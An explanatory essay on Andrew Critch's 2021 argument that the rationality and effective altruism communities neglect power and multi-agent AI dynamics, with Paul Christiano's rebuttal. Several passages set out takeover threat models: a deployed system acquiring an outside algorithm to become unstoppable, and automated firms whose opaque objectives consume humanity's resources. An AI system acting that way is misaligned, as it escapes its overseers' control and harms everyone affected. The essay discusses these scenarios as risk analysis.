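# Andrew Critch on power dynamics as a blind spot in thinking about AI

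## What did Critch say AI safety researchers were failing to see?

*Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot in our collective world-modeling* is an essay that the AI researcher Andrew Critch posted on 1 June 2021 on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning well where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. Critch argued that people around the forum and in the overlapping effective altruism movement had developed a bias against thinking about power. Within that subject, he was most concerned about what happens when many AI systems act for many different people and organisations.

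The rationality community is the group around LessWrong, and effective altruists use evidence and argument to look for the most effective ways to do good. By 2021, many in both groups believed that advanced AI could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began as the Singularity Institute, had done much to spread that belief. According to Critch, the rationality community, and MIRI in particular, once accounted for a significant share of all public discussion about the future of AI. That was no longer true by 2021, when OpenAI and DeepMind were separate companies pursuing advanced AI and the US and Chinese governments had both made statements about its importance.

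Critch wrote as a member of this community, using "we" and "our" throughout the essay. The profile of him on LessWrong lists a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley, time as an algorithmic stock trader and a research fellowship at MIRI. He also co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, one of the community's organisations. By 2020 he was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley.

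### One principal or many

A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts. Much AI safety research is about how to get one AI system to do what one principal wants, a problem known as single/single alignment. Critch uses "multi/multi dynamics" to mean the interaction of many AI systems serving many principals.

The vocabulary comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a long report that Critch wrote in 2020 with David Krueger, then at the Mila institute in Montréal. ARCHES classifies situations by how many humans delegate a task and how many AI systems they delegate it to, with the humans counted first. An institution can count as a single human if it is united and organised enough for an AI system to treat it as one. The intermediate cases are single/multi (one human, several AI systems) and multi/single (several humans sharing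 one system).

Critch and Krueger observed that most technical work on catastrophic risk from AI had concentrated on the single/single case. They acknowledged that this is the simplest case to think about, and that getting an AI system to do what even one person wants is still hard in many domains. But they worried that a single/single situation would not last long once the AI system was powerful. Outsiders would want to own it or share control of it. Its creators, who might never have settled what to do if they succeeded, could disagree about how to use it. They would also have a commercial reason to sell copies, and rival groups would have reasons to reproduce what it could do. ARCHES calls this prediction the multiplicity thesis: soon after one principal can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will probably be incentives for more principals to get involved, for more such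 systems to appear, or both.

If that is right, oversight designed for one principal leaves many risks unaddressed. Competing teams may cut back on safety work to get ahead, even when each understands the danger. Harm may also come from a combination of systems that nobody planned. In one scenario in ARCHES, Group A deploys an AI system that manages machine learning projects but lacks a key ability. Group B separately releases an open-source algorithm. Group A's system finds the algorithm, uses it to acquire that ability, and becomes what ARCHES calls prepotent, meaning it could transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that no group of humans could stop. Neither group did the work of making a prepotent system safe, because neither had built one.

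This argument from incentives is fairly persuasive, but it does not show that anyone needs to do *technical* research on multi/multi problems in advance. Perhaps people would handle a world of many obedient AI systems with the tools they already have, such as treaties and standards bodies. Critch and Krueger gave two examples that support this optimistic view. Scientists discovered in 1973 that CFCs damage the ozone layer, and by 1987 governments had signed a protocol to ban them. A loosely organised community of engineers has also managed to govern the basic protocols of the internet. For the pessimistic view, they cited the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, which came about through the trading algorithms of competing firms, and the First World War, in which commanders' tactics lagged behind their weapons. They did not claim that these few analogies settle the matter. They offered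 a value judgement rather than a forecast, that it is wise to work out the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before the world urgently needs the answers.

ARCHES also declined to rank its twenty-nine research directions. But in an interview about the report on a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, Critch said what he thought was the most likely source of existential risk. It was side effects of competition among many AI systems and their stakeholders, in areas where industry has no natural incentive to take care of safety. In November 2020 he scored fields of research in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. Preference learning, a single/single field in which AI systems work out what a person wants, got 1 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety. Multi-agent reinforcement learning,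 in which many AI agents learn in a shared environment, got only 2, less than the 4 he gave to a single/single field concerned with limiting side effects, so the scores did not simply depend on the number of agents. He described all the scores as "entirely subjective".

### Disaster without a culprit

On 31 March 2021, two months before the essay on power, Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories meant to make the danger concrete. "Multipolar" describes a world with several AI-enabled powers, none of them dominant. In the main story, software that automates management spreads through nearly every industry, because companies that do without it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, but they also sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to argue in court or to a regulator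 that they are doing harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, nobody can stop them, and they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

Critch then retold the story with the parts rearranged but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and keep up with the companies, which in the original had abandoned them for digital currencies. He called this kind of pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. In the automation stories, competitive pressure to produce keeps the process on course. Critch thought that giving each AI system better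 preferences and reducing the competitive pressure were both valuable remedies, and arguably both necessary.

These scenarios are invented, and Critch presented them that way. How persuasive they are depends on how realistic a reader already finds the market pressure in them. They also involve more than multi/multi failure, because the companies in them pursue opaque objectives that turn out to be misaligned with human interests. A sceptic could fairly say that better single/single alignment would have prevented the failures.

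### Two obedient AIs

A smaller example, in which single/single alignment is completely solved, isolates the point. Two firms each own an AI system that does exactly what its owner wants. Each firm must choose between deploying its system carefully, with thorough testing, and deploying it fast. The payoffs, which are made up for illustration, are as follows.

| | Firm B careful | Firm B fast |
|---|---|---|
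| **Firm A careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Firm A fast** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If Firm B is careful, Firm A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If Firm B goes fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by going fast. So A does better by going fast whatever B does. The table is symmetrical, so B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 2 when both could have had 3 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

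Neither AI system has malfunctioned or disobeyed. Each would correctly advise its owner to go fast if asked. Making the systems more obedient would change nothing, because the problem is the payoffs and the firms' inability to hold each other to an agreement.

Changing the payoffs does help. If a regulator imposes a penalty worth 1.5 on any firm that deploys fast, a firm that goes fast alone gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by being careful. When both go fast, each gets 0.5, less than the 1 it would get by being careful alone. Being careful is now the better choice whatever the other firm does. Repetition can also help. If the firms face the same choice every year, and each will go fast for good once the other has done so, then a firm that goes fast first gains 1 in that year and loses 1 in every year after. Staying careful is the better choice as long as the firm values next year's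 payoff at least half as much as this year's.

So the example is compatible with the optimistic view in ARCHES, because whether obedient AI systems lead their owners into a trap depends on how often the owners meet and who can penalise them. The example also leaves out everyone outside the two firms, who are the people most relevant to existential risk. If fast deployment endangers them too, the table doesn't include their losses, and neither firm has a reason to count them.

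### The claim about the community

By mid-2021, Critch had been arguing for some time that problems of this kind deserved more attention. He begins his essay on power by saying that he had found it much harder to convince LessWrong readers and people around them than to convince AI researchers who cared about ethics in a general way but had no close ties to the rationality or effective altruism communities.

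Critch argued that the two communities had become "systematically biased to ignore multi/multi dynamics, and power dynamics more generally". He rejected another explanation, which he said more than one LessWrong reader had given him in private, almost certainly in good faith. They reasoned that the two communities take unusual care over how they form beliefs, so if they pay little attention to multi/multi dynamics, perhaps the topic is unimportant and the outside researchers who care about it have simply picked up the fashions of their institutions.

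The difference Critch noticed in his conversations could mean that the community has a blind spot about the topic, or that it has judged the topic well and neglected it for that reason. He favors the first explanation because he was already convinced that the topic matters. ARCHES and the multipolar failure post argue for that view, and the essay does not repeat the argument. The observation is also limited evidence, because he did not say how many conversations he had or how he chose the people he spoke to. His account gives little way to distinguish people who were unpersuaded for good reasons from people with a bias.

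Critch's thesis combines a narrow claim and a broad one. The narrow claim is about multi/multi dynamics, a research topic with identifiable problems and papers, so one could at least try to measure how much work a community does on it. The broad claim is about power and politics in general, which is more a matter of habits and skills. A group could produce excellent mathematics on how AI systems might bargain and still be hopeless at understanding a legislature. Critch was more definite about the narrow claim. In his conclusion, he wrote that he personally thought a blind spot had developed around the technical issues, though it might be starting to clear since *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 paper by Allan Dafoe and colleagues. He said only that the aversion to politics "may also be weakening" the community's ability to understand the political world. His title is also tentative,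 with its "blind spot or blurry spot". In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the essay lumped different activities together.

Critch was unusually open about how little evidence some of his claims rested on. He gave each part of the essay an "epistemic status" label, a LessWrong custom for telling readers how far to trust a passage. Of the ten labels, five cite personal experience or personal reflections, and two are wholly or partly speculation. The other three cite facts that the public can check, in one case only "somewhat", and cover points of history, such as what MIRI had published and when. The passage stating the thesis is labelled "personal experience", and the conclusion "personal reflections". Going by these labels, the thesis is the testimony of a well-placed insider. His testimony is useful because few people had spent as long arguing about this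 topic both inside and outside the community, but he was also reporting on how well his own arguments had been received.

Critch's essay is about the community's habits of attention, and most of it consists of his guesses about how those habits formed. He wrote little about power itself. He didn't define the term, explain who holds power over AI or how they might lose it, or offer a model that could predict what a company or a government would do next.

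## Why would people who care about good reasoning avoid the subject?

Critch started from the observation that LessWrong readers were harder to convince than AI researchers outside the community. He proposed five causes for the blind spot, and some explain this difference better than others. A cause that affects both groups equally, such as the difficulty of the subject, may explain why so few people work on it, but it can't explain why LessWrong readers were harder to convince.

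### Silence as a policy

According to *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, influential thinkers in the rationality community deliberately avoided discussing multi/multi dynamics for a time. They feared that businesses and state leaders would start to worry about whose values powerful AI would serve, and would go to war over it, ideologically or physically. Critch says he sometimes kept quiet for the same reason.

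Critch's main evidence is a passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and wrote much of LessWrong's early material. In its early years, MIRI used "Friendly" to describe an AI that would be safe and good for humanity. Yudkowsky recalled a vague sense of common purpose among people working on the problem, which he had to defend "every time some wise fool sniffed and said 'Friendly to who?'" He held Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015, at least partly responsible for destroying it. But he allowed that it may have been inevitable that someone much weaker would do the same, and that the chance of preserving the common purpose may always have been practically zero.

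A commenter pointed to a 2004 document in which Yudkowsky proposed a goal for a future superintelligent AI, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. One of his requirements was that the design should not give people a motive to fight over it. Yudkowsky was therefore already worried about such conflict in 2004, but the document is a poor example of avoiding the subject, because he was publicly discussing how to build something that rival groups could all accept.

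Critch argued in 2021 that silence no longer helped. He said that LessWrong's avoidance of the topic would not make OpenAI and DeepMind merge, or make the US and Chinese governments take back what they had said about AI. He left open whether the silence had once been right. He wrote that perhaps competition would have emerged anyway, and it was hubristic of the community to think itself so important. One commenter found this much too lenient, saying it was "blindingly obvious in 1995" that competition would probably be decisive and that hiding from it would lead to dangerous mistakes. The commenter cited nothing from 1995. Even someone who expected competition could have thought that talking about it would make it worse.

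Deliberate silence alone doesn't produce a bias, since people who avoid a topic because they consider it explosive should be easy to persuade that it matters. Critch's explanation also requires newcomers to notice that nobody discusses the topic and conclude that it is unimportant. *Politics is an EA blindspot* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar process for politics generally. Without public conversation, people never get social permission to treat the issue as a top priority. Effective altruists also tend to defer to senior figures, so newcomers see that no one seems to care. Neglect can therefore outlast its original reasons even if nobody involved dislikes politics.

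### Critch's own case for restraint

In March 2026, Critch argued for a different kind of restraint in *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*. He distinguished enmity from conflict. Parties in a conflict may be trying hard to find an arrangement that suits both, whereas enemies generally aren't looking for one. Telling two groups that they are enemies can help make it true, because each becomes more confident that it must destroy the other to get what it wants. Critch argued that even someone who sincerely believes two leaders hate each other can choose how often and where to say so.

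Critch's public example was a social media post in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the leaders of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch doubted that they would. He noticed that none of the top-ranked replies asked whether it was helpful to encourage hostility between military leaders and AI developers. He guessed that perhaps hundreds of people were doing something similar to some degree. Many of his observations came from private or semi-private conversations, so readers can't check them.

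This is mostly consistent with what he wrote in 2021. He had wanted more thought about how parties with different interests could live with powerful AI, and describing those parties as enemies makes cooperation between them harder. But he seems to have changed his mind about how much effect words can have. In 2021 he thought it no longer made sense to worry that blog posts or papers alone would alarm states and big companies over who would control AI. By 2026 he thought careless public statements could push powerful groups towards catastrophe, which is close to the fear behind the old silence. Admittedly, a message to a cabinet secretary is different from a technical paper, and the community may have had more influence by then. Critch did not discuss the change.

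One commenter objected that this sort of restraint distorts the search for truth. As an example, the commenter cited the relationship between Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, which very likely, in the commenter's view, went beyond ordinary competition. Policymakers attend AI summits and researchers write governance plans on the assumption that such leaders can work together about as well as other business leaders. If that assumption is false, the commenter argued, someone needs to say so publicly. The commenter added that many people hold truth-seeking sacred and can quickly turn against anyone who optimizes for something else, even a little.

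The objection is a good one, and it resembles Critch's own complaint in 2021 that avoiding politics was weakening the community's understanding of the political world. He would presumably reply that frankly discussing whether two executives can cooperate is different from telling one of them that the other wants to destroy him. That distinction seems right for the extreme cases, but it helps less with a sober public article that concludes the two men are enemies.

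Another commenter pointed out that enmity can be one-sided. If group A already treats group B as an enemy, a warning may leave B better off, and people who promote enmity would often say they are giving one. Critch had claimed only that a harmful pathway exists, and said it was hard to judge whether the benefits of open discussion outweigh the harm. His older thesis also got some support from an unlikely source, a commenter who regarded the people trying to build superintelligence as enemies and complained that almost all LessWrong readers are "way too conflict-avoidant".

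### Resistance learned in argument

Critch's second cause comes from his years as a graduate student. Around 2010 to 2013, when he told other students that AI could threaten human existence, they often asked who would get to decide how safe it should be, or whose values a safe AI would serve. These are reasonable questions, but in his experience people almost always used them to steer the conversation away from extinction rather than to work out how multiple parties might prevent it together. He became resistant to anyone who raised them. By 2015 he had started to think that interactions among many stakeholders would affect existential risk even at a technical level. When he said so, others who worried about that risk seemed to react as he once had, with what he called an "immune response".

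His account of his own thinking is credible because he is describing a mistake he thinks he made. Applying it to other people relies on a resemblance between their reactions and his, though he did suggest that many readers had probably had the same experience. If he is right, people who spent the early 2010s defending AI risk to sceptics should resist the topic more than people who joined later, when fewer listeners needed convincing that the risk was real. Nobody in the comments reported looking for this difference.

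### "Politics is the Mind-Killer"

The third cause is an aversion to politics, which Critch connected with Yudkowsky's *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (18 February 2007), one of LessWrong's best-known essays. Yudkowsky argued that people evolved in conditions where being on the wrong side of a political argument could get them killed. He said they still treat arguments as soldiers, feeling that they must support every argument for their side and attack every argument for the other.

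Yudkowsky advised writers who want to make a point about rationality to avoid examples from contemporary politics, because they distract and alienate readers. He cited a standard AI puzzle about whether Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, is a pacifist as an example of what to avoid. He said that writers making a point about politics itself could use Louis XVI, and that those discussing a current dispute should avoid gratuitous digs at a whole party. He called politics an important domain to which individuals should apply their rationality, and said he was not telling anyone to be apolitical.

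Critch acknowledged this but was concerned about the essay's effects. It opens with "People go funny in the head when talking about politics", and readers who doubt their own ability to stay sane might avoid the subject. Without practice, they would get worse at discussing it. Over time, the community might also attract people who dislike politics and put off everyone else.

To show how prominent the essay was, Critch adapted the h-index, a measure of academic citations. He found 32 LessWrong posts that cited the essay and had at least 32 karma each (karma is the site's score from readers' votes). The same measure gives 45 for the list of citing posts as of mid-2026. People kept citing the essay, but they didn't necessarily follow its advice. One of the 45 is a 2012 post called *"Politics is the mind-killer" is the mind-killer*. Others cover the Russian invasion of Ukraine and what politicians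 in Washington say about advanced AI. Critch's own essay is also on the list.

Better evidence comes from *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples* (2021), a LessWrong post published a few months before Critch's. Its author wrote that many people remembered only the title of *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, which some took as a verdict against all politics, and that the site "ended up having a vague norm about avoiding politics at all". The author was unsure whether that norm was good, but endorsed the site's practice of allowing political posts and keeping them off the front page. This practice reduces how much politics readers see, whatever they feel about the subject. In the comments, a moderator worried about the political content of a popular series on Covid-19, for which the site was making an explicit exception.

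The norm against politics was real, and people other than Critch had noticed it, but it is much less clear that the norm affected thinking about multi/multi dynamics. A reader who avoids arguments about Republicans could still study how AI systems might bargain. One commenter on Critch's essay, who largely shared his impression of an anti-politics bias, noted that posts on voting theory were popular on LessWrong even though they are explicitly political. Critch's only other evidence was that at least five people he respected in the community found it hard to think about topics on which their friends or co-workers disagreed with them. That is a difficulty with disagreement in general, and he offered no comparison with people outside the community. In the comments, he added fear of manipulation as another cause.

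### Starting with the simplest case

MIRI's 2015 technical research agenda was about aligning a single AI system with a single principal. Critch thought this was a sensible place to start, since mathematicians learn to approach a confusing problem through its simplest non-trivial example. He suspected, though he labelled this speculation, that MIRI's friends and fans went on to over-defend the framing because they were defending MIRI itself. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng was comparing worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. In response to such dismissals, it was often more important to insist that a powerful AI system could be misaligned at all than to add that people would also disagree about how to use it.

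Critch granted that some influences from MIRI's circle went the other way. He thought *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky's 2017 book about how systems of people get stuck in arrangements that serve them badly, could help readers think about politics. He also cited a 2015 paper on reflective oracles, a mathematical device for agents that have to reason about other agents as capable as themselves. When such agents try to predict each other, their reasoning can become circular, and the device lets them reach consistent predictions. Critch thought the paper probably had little effect on the wider discussion, and a commenter had not seen the idea mentioned in years.

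These counterexamples somewhat weaken the explanation. The leading advocate of the single/single framing wrote a popular book about failures among many agents, so the framing did not stop him from thinking about them. The framing may still have affected what his readers counted as alignment research, which would be enough for Critch's argument.

His last cause is that many people ignore a problem until a solution seems plausible, and sometimes even believe the problem does not exist. For years, people asked MIRI what a solution to alignment would look like and, when they got no answer, decided that alignment was not a real problem. Critch thought that technology for cooperation between AI systems was now in a similar position, though researchers had begun to define its problems. One commenter fits his description fairly well, having found the essay abstract and asked what they should do to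 examine multi/multi dynamics. The question was also fair, because the essay gave readers few instructions.

This habit doesn't explain the gap between the rationality community and outsiders well. The community took alignment seriously when no solution was in sight, so one would expect its members to be less prone to the habit than most AI researchers.

### Explanations that need less aversion

Several commenters offered their own explanations. One said that both communities lean strongly towards mistake theory, a term from *Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018) by Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with rationalists. Mistake theorists treat politics like medicine, with the state as a sick patient and the citizens as doctors who argue about the best cure. Conflict theorists treat it as a war between groups with different interests, in which the outcome depends more on power than on who has the better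 argument. Alexander called this division a massive oversimplification and put himself on the mistake side, though with less confidence than before.

The commenter suspected that both outlooks are partly emotional defences, and that mistake theorists don't want to face the possibility that some people cannot be reasoned with. If power matters, some disputes will end in a fight however much people talk, so mistake theorists have a motive to believe that power doesn't matter. *Blind spot* (2018), a blog post critical of Alexander, said something similar about him, describing "a dread of conflict so complete" that he could not see real disagreement. But people can also have intellectual reasons for favouring mistake theory. In a later post, *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist*, Alexander argued that simple versions of conflict theory are clearly wrong, though he conceded that this does not make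 simple mistake theory right.

The suggestion surprised another commenter, because a standard story about AI risk involves an enormous imbalance of power. In it, a superhuman system pursues a trivial goal, such as making paperclips, at humanity's expense. Mistake theorists also typically discuss principal-agent problems and aligning incentives, which are very close to multi/multi dynamics. Alexander's essay opens with a magazine's complaint that socialists never talk about these topics. A community of mistake theorists might neglect struggles for power, but it should be unusually interested in designing rules under which many AI systems cooperate. If it neglects both, mistake theory is not the main reason for the neglect.

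Another commenter thought the difficulty of problems with many agents was enough to explain why fewer people work on them. As evidence, the commenter said that game theorists have produced more results on the prisoner's dilemma than on the stag hunt. In a stag hunt, the hunters do best if they all hunt the stag, but anyone who hunts it alone gets nothing, so each may settle for a hare. The comparison is weak because both games can have just two players, but the general point is plausible. Difficulty should deter outside researchers too, but the commenter noted that LessWrong has many lay readers, who may prefer simpler problems. If so, professional researchers in the community should be about as receptive to the subject as those outside it, and the resistance should come mainly from laypeople.

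Two people described a division of labour. One knew that power dynamics were important but chose to specialize in aligning a single system, leaving the rest to groups such as the AI governance researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The other thought both problems were urgent and unsolved, and worked on alignment because they had "nothing intelligent to say" about the competitive human world. Neither sounds averse to the topic. People who have specialized in this way should be willing to recommend and fund multi/multi work and able to name someone who does it, which would be harder for people who are avoiding the subject.

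Others disagreed with Critch on the merits. One was excited about research on bargaining and cooperation, but did not think it obvious that it would do more good than technical alignment research. This commenter said the disagreement was about particular arguments and that a general aversion to political thinking did not easily explain it. Another held that the outcome still depends on whether the first project to build superhuman AI makes it safe. A third doubted that rivalry between countries would matter much once such a system existed. These positions may be wrong, but they are reasons for disagreeing, and people who hold them should be able to restate Critch's argument and say which step they reject.

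The discussion has very little data that could help decide between these explanations. One commenter searched LessWrong for "confidence building measures", a term from diplomacy for steps that rivals take to reassure each other, and found five mentions, of which two were the commenter's own and two were incidental. That suggests people on LessWrong have neglected at least one practical tool for managing conflict, but it doesn't show why.

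A commenter who found the argument decent warned that the phrase "power dynamics" would lead many readers to dismiss the essay, and rightly, because "power" summarizes outcomes without explaining how they come about. The commenter preferred "bargaining dynamics". Someone else replied that power is hard to model because it is partly self-reinforcing: A is powerful because B obeys, and B obeys because A is powerful. One could test the effect of the wording by giving two groups of LessWrong readers the same technical argument about many AI systems, calling the subject "power dynamics" for one group and "bargaining dynamics" for the other. If difficulty or specialization explains the neglect, the name should make little difference. If aversion to politics explains it, readers should find the argument less important when it is about "power". A dislike of vague vocabulary could produce the same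 result, so the experiment would also need a version that defines "power" precisely. Readers who objected only to the vagueness should no longer find that version less important.

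## Was the gap in understanding conflict or in trying to shift power?

Paul Christiano, who had recently founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), thought that Critch was treating two activities as one. In the comments on *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, he argued that the rationality and effective altruism communities often study how AI systems acting for many stakeholders might bargain with each other, but rarely choose their own actions based on how they will affect the balance of power.

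He gave two estimates as evidence about bargaining. He judged from the proceedings of NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine learning conference, that under 2% of the work concerned situations with several AI systems. He put the share at 10 to 20% for effective altruists and rationalists, counting topics such as game theory among AI systems, alignment schemes with several principals, protocols for reaching agreements, and AI designs that could reassure other organisations. He added that the two communities were nearly as interested in AI governance as in technical alignment. They had these interests even though many of them believed that power would be unusually concentrated in the most important period of AI deployment, a view Christiano mostly did not share.

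These are Christiano's rough estimates. He said the comparison was hard to make, and he did not list the papers he had counted. NeurIPS covers all of machine learning, so a small share of its papers could still outnumber a large share of a small community's. But the shares differ by at least a factor of five, so moderate errors would not reverse which is larger. Christiano asked Critch for his own figures, and Critch offered none.

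Christiano's estimates are compatible with Critch's report that LessWrong readers were harder to convince. Someone who has thought about AI bargaining for years and decided that it deserves 15% of the field's effort may well resist a plea for 30%, while a researcher who has never considered the topic may readily agree that it deserves more than nothing. This could explain Critch's experience without any bias, though neither man raised it.

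### Compared with whom?

Critch agreed that the community was "clearly over-performing" the average machine learning researcher, but said his conclusion did not depend on this. He was concerned that the community was doing worse than "the forces that will actually shape the future", which he thought were driven mainly by the people most skilled at shifting the balance of power. He also had the impression that the community disdained those skills.

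This changes the comparison from AI researchers who cared about ethics to the world's most influential elites. Almost any group would fall short of that standard, so falling short is not evidence of a bias peculiar to rationalists. To show such a bias, Critch would need some sign that a similar group without the community's history, such as mathematicians who had never read LessWrong, comes closer to the standard. The new standard makes more sense as practical advice. A community that hopes to influence what governments and companies do with AI will have to deal with people who are very good at politics, and understanding power better than a typical NeurIPS author will be little help.

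The difference in skill can be very large. *Reflections on AISI*, a blog post by a departing member of the UK's AI Security Institute, describes Robert Caro's biography of the US president Lyndon Johnson, which presents him as far better at politics than nearly everyone around him. The post compares his career to a game in which everyone has the same rules, but one player is so much stronger that the rules might as well favour him. The two-firm example treats the firms as equally able, whereas someone with Johnson's abilities would probably try to change the payoffs.

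Critch did not say how one would measure the community's skill against such people. One could start with a forecasting contest in which LessWrong readers, lobbyists and legislative staff all predict whether a bill will pass, who will win a boardroom fight, or which companies will sign an agreement. That would measure how well they understand power. To test whether they can choose good actions, one could put them in the same simulated negotiation and have judges score the results without knowing who played which role. Real careers are a worse guide, because successful politicians and executives also have money, office and luck. And if one identifies the most skilled people by their success, one cannot then use that success to test whether skill caused it.

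### From fear of manipulation to ignorance of power

Critch accepted Christiano's request to separate things, but he wanted three activities:

1. thinking about how power dynamics play out in the world;
2. thinking about which actions would be best, given that understanding;
3. choosing those actions, which can include trying to shift the balance of power.

He believed the community had correctable weaknesses in all three, and was more confident of this than of any particular explanation. But he thought a strong fear of manipulation was probably one cause in many people. They experience activity 3 as manipulation, react with fear, disgust, anger or anxiety, and begin to avoid it. The avoidance then spreads to activities 1 and 2. A person who dislikes being lobbied, for example, might never learn how lobbying works.

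That could happen, but fear can also have the opposite effect. People who are afraid of fraud sometimes study how it works. Critch's second attempt at an explanation allows for both reactions. He assigned letters to five things.

| Letter | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| A | Anxiety, fear, disgust or anger about being manipulated |
| B | A filter bubble around early narratives about aligning one AI system with one stakeholder |
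| C | Commitment to the art of thinking well |
| S | Skill at thinking about power dynamics |
| D | Disdain for people who have that skill |

He then proposed four effects. In Effect 1, A increases C, which he considered healthy. In Effect 2, C increases S, and he thought this was probably why the community outperformed mainstream AI researchers. In Effect 3, A reduces S in people who turn their anxiety into avoidance of the topic. In Effect 4, the other three effects make it easy to form a filter bubble whose members ignore power dynamics around AI and count on single-stakeholder alignment to save the world.

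Anxiety therefore raises skill by one route and lowers it by another. Suppose one more unit of anxiety (A) raises C by p and directly lowers skill (S) by r, and one more unit of C raises S by q. The net change in skill is then pq − r. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, the indirect gain is 0.3, so one more unit of anxiety adds 0.1 to skill overall when r is 0.2 and takes away 0.1 when r is 0.4. Critch gave no magnitudes, so we can't tell whether the net effect is positive or negative.

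It may also differ between people, since Critch said that Effect 3 applies only to some. If r stays at 0.4 but applies to only half the community, the avoiders lose 0.1 and the others gain 0.3, so average skill rises by 0.1. In that case, simply making everyone less anxious would lower the average. Critch instead wanted to leave C alone and weaken Effect 3, by making people's anxiety better calibrated and giving them room to think and write about power among many stakeholders. In the example, this means reducing r while keeping p and q the same.

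D appears in none of the four effects, which is odd because disdain for political skill was one of his main complaints. Perhaps people who despise skilled operators don't learn from them, which would make D a cause of low S. Or disdain could be another result of anxiety, with little influence of its own. The list also has no variable for practice, which is surely a large part of why professional politicians are better at politics than people who write about AI, so it doesn't fully explain the gap between the community and elites.

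Critch also said that he was worried about "the average lesswrong reader" or the average AI researcher interested in alignment, not about Christiano, who he knew thought about bargaining. Both men could be right. If a few specialists produce most of the work on many AI systems, that work could make up 15% of the community's output while the average reader hardly thinks about the subject.

### Conflict analysis and power-shifting

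Christiano replied by defining two ways of setting priorities, which he called X and Y. X, or conflict analysis, means setting them by thinking about the dynamics of conflict and how they affect everyone's ability to get what they all want. Y, or power-shifting, means setting them by thinking about how actions change the balance of power and how "we" should be trying to change it. He believed that the alignment community does a lot of conflict analysis and traditionally avoids power-shifting. He thought Critch had mostly explained why the community might be "inappropriately averse" to power-shifting.

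In the two-firm example, both firms deploy their AI systems fast although both would be better off being careful. Someone doing conflict analysis would try to find out why the firms are stuck, and might propose inspections or a penalty for fast deployment. Someone focused on power-shifting might decide that Firm A's managers are more responsible than Firm B's and try to help A win, perhaps by recruiting B's engineers or persuading officials to restrict B's chip supply. If that works but a third firm takes B's place, A and the new firm will face the same payoffs, and so the same incentive to deploy fast.

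The activities are harder to separate once somebody tries to carry out the proposal. A penalty needs a regulator strong enough to impose it, and one or both firms may lobby against it. Passing the law shifts power from the firms to the regulator. This is a good reason to take Critch's concern about political skill seriously, because people who are good only at analyzing conflict might design a rule that would help everyone but not know how to get it adopted.

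Christiano gave several reasons for thinking that Critch's evidence was mostly about power-shifting:

- Critch had described elites as people who go around shifting the balance of power.
- In Christiano's experience, power-shifting derails conversations about alignment perhaps ten times as often as conflict analysis does. Alignment researchers often bring up conflict themselves, as a research topic and as a justification for their work.
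- *Politics is the Mind-Killer* is mainly about doing politics, and people tend to cite it when someone on LessWrong starts doing so.
- Fear of manipulation could plausibly make people worse at power-shifting, but he thought the link to conflict analysis was a stretch.
- Critch had mentioned people who struggle to think about topics on which their friends disagree with them. Christiano thought this was most relevant to disputes over who should have power.
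- The works that Critch credited with improving the community's thinking were about conflict analysis, which suggests that the community was not short of it.

The last two points and the one about *Politics is the Mind-Killer* are fairly convincing. The tenfold figure is another personal impression. Christiano was less persuasive about Yudkowsky's remarks on Elon Musk, which he read as a complaint that Musk had acted to change which group gets power. That reading fits the part about Musk, but Yudkowsky was also complaining about people who merely asked "Friendly to who?"

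Two other parts of Critch's essay are even harder to explain as reactions to attempts to shift power: the old policy of silence about competition, under which people avoided analyzing conflict, and the "immune response" to his technical point about many stakeholders. Christiano did not address the policy of silence in his list. In his experience, most alignment researchers quickly agree when someone presents a conflict between stakeholders as a way for alignment to fail. They resist, he said, when the person asking "who" seems "eager to get started on the fighting". Critch and Christiano reported different experiences of the same community, and neither had data to show which was more typical.

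Christiano's definitions also don't separate studying power from trying to shift it. He wrote that conflict analysis "involves thinking about politics" and that power-shifting "mostly is politics", yet his definition of power-shifting begins with thinking about how actions change the balance of power. A historian can study how Johnson gained control of the Senate without wanting to control anything. If the community avoids that sort of study, it has a gap in understanding, even though Christiano's definitions would count such study towards power-shifting. The AI researcher Richard Ngo described a related gap in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a collection of his brief posts, where he wrote that rationalists and effective altruists are often averse to thinking about how incentives and power dynamics skew their own thinking. He made this general observation as an aside while describing how an alignment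 organisation had withdrawn a job offer because of his political views. His one example was his own failure to consider the problem before accepting the job.

Christiano cared about the distinction partly because he worried about alignment research. Outside the community, he said, there is strong social pressure to turn any discussion of alignment into one about who should have power, and academics and people in industry were finding it harder to resist. He was fine with a lot of discussion about power, but he wanted improving alignment to remain a separate project that may need substantial investment. If people treat conflict analysis and power-shifting as one subject, they may imagine alignment researchers on one side and everyone interested in conflict on the other. He thought many of the important divisions have alignment and conflict analysis on one side and power-shifting on the other.

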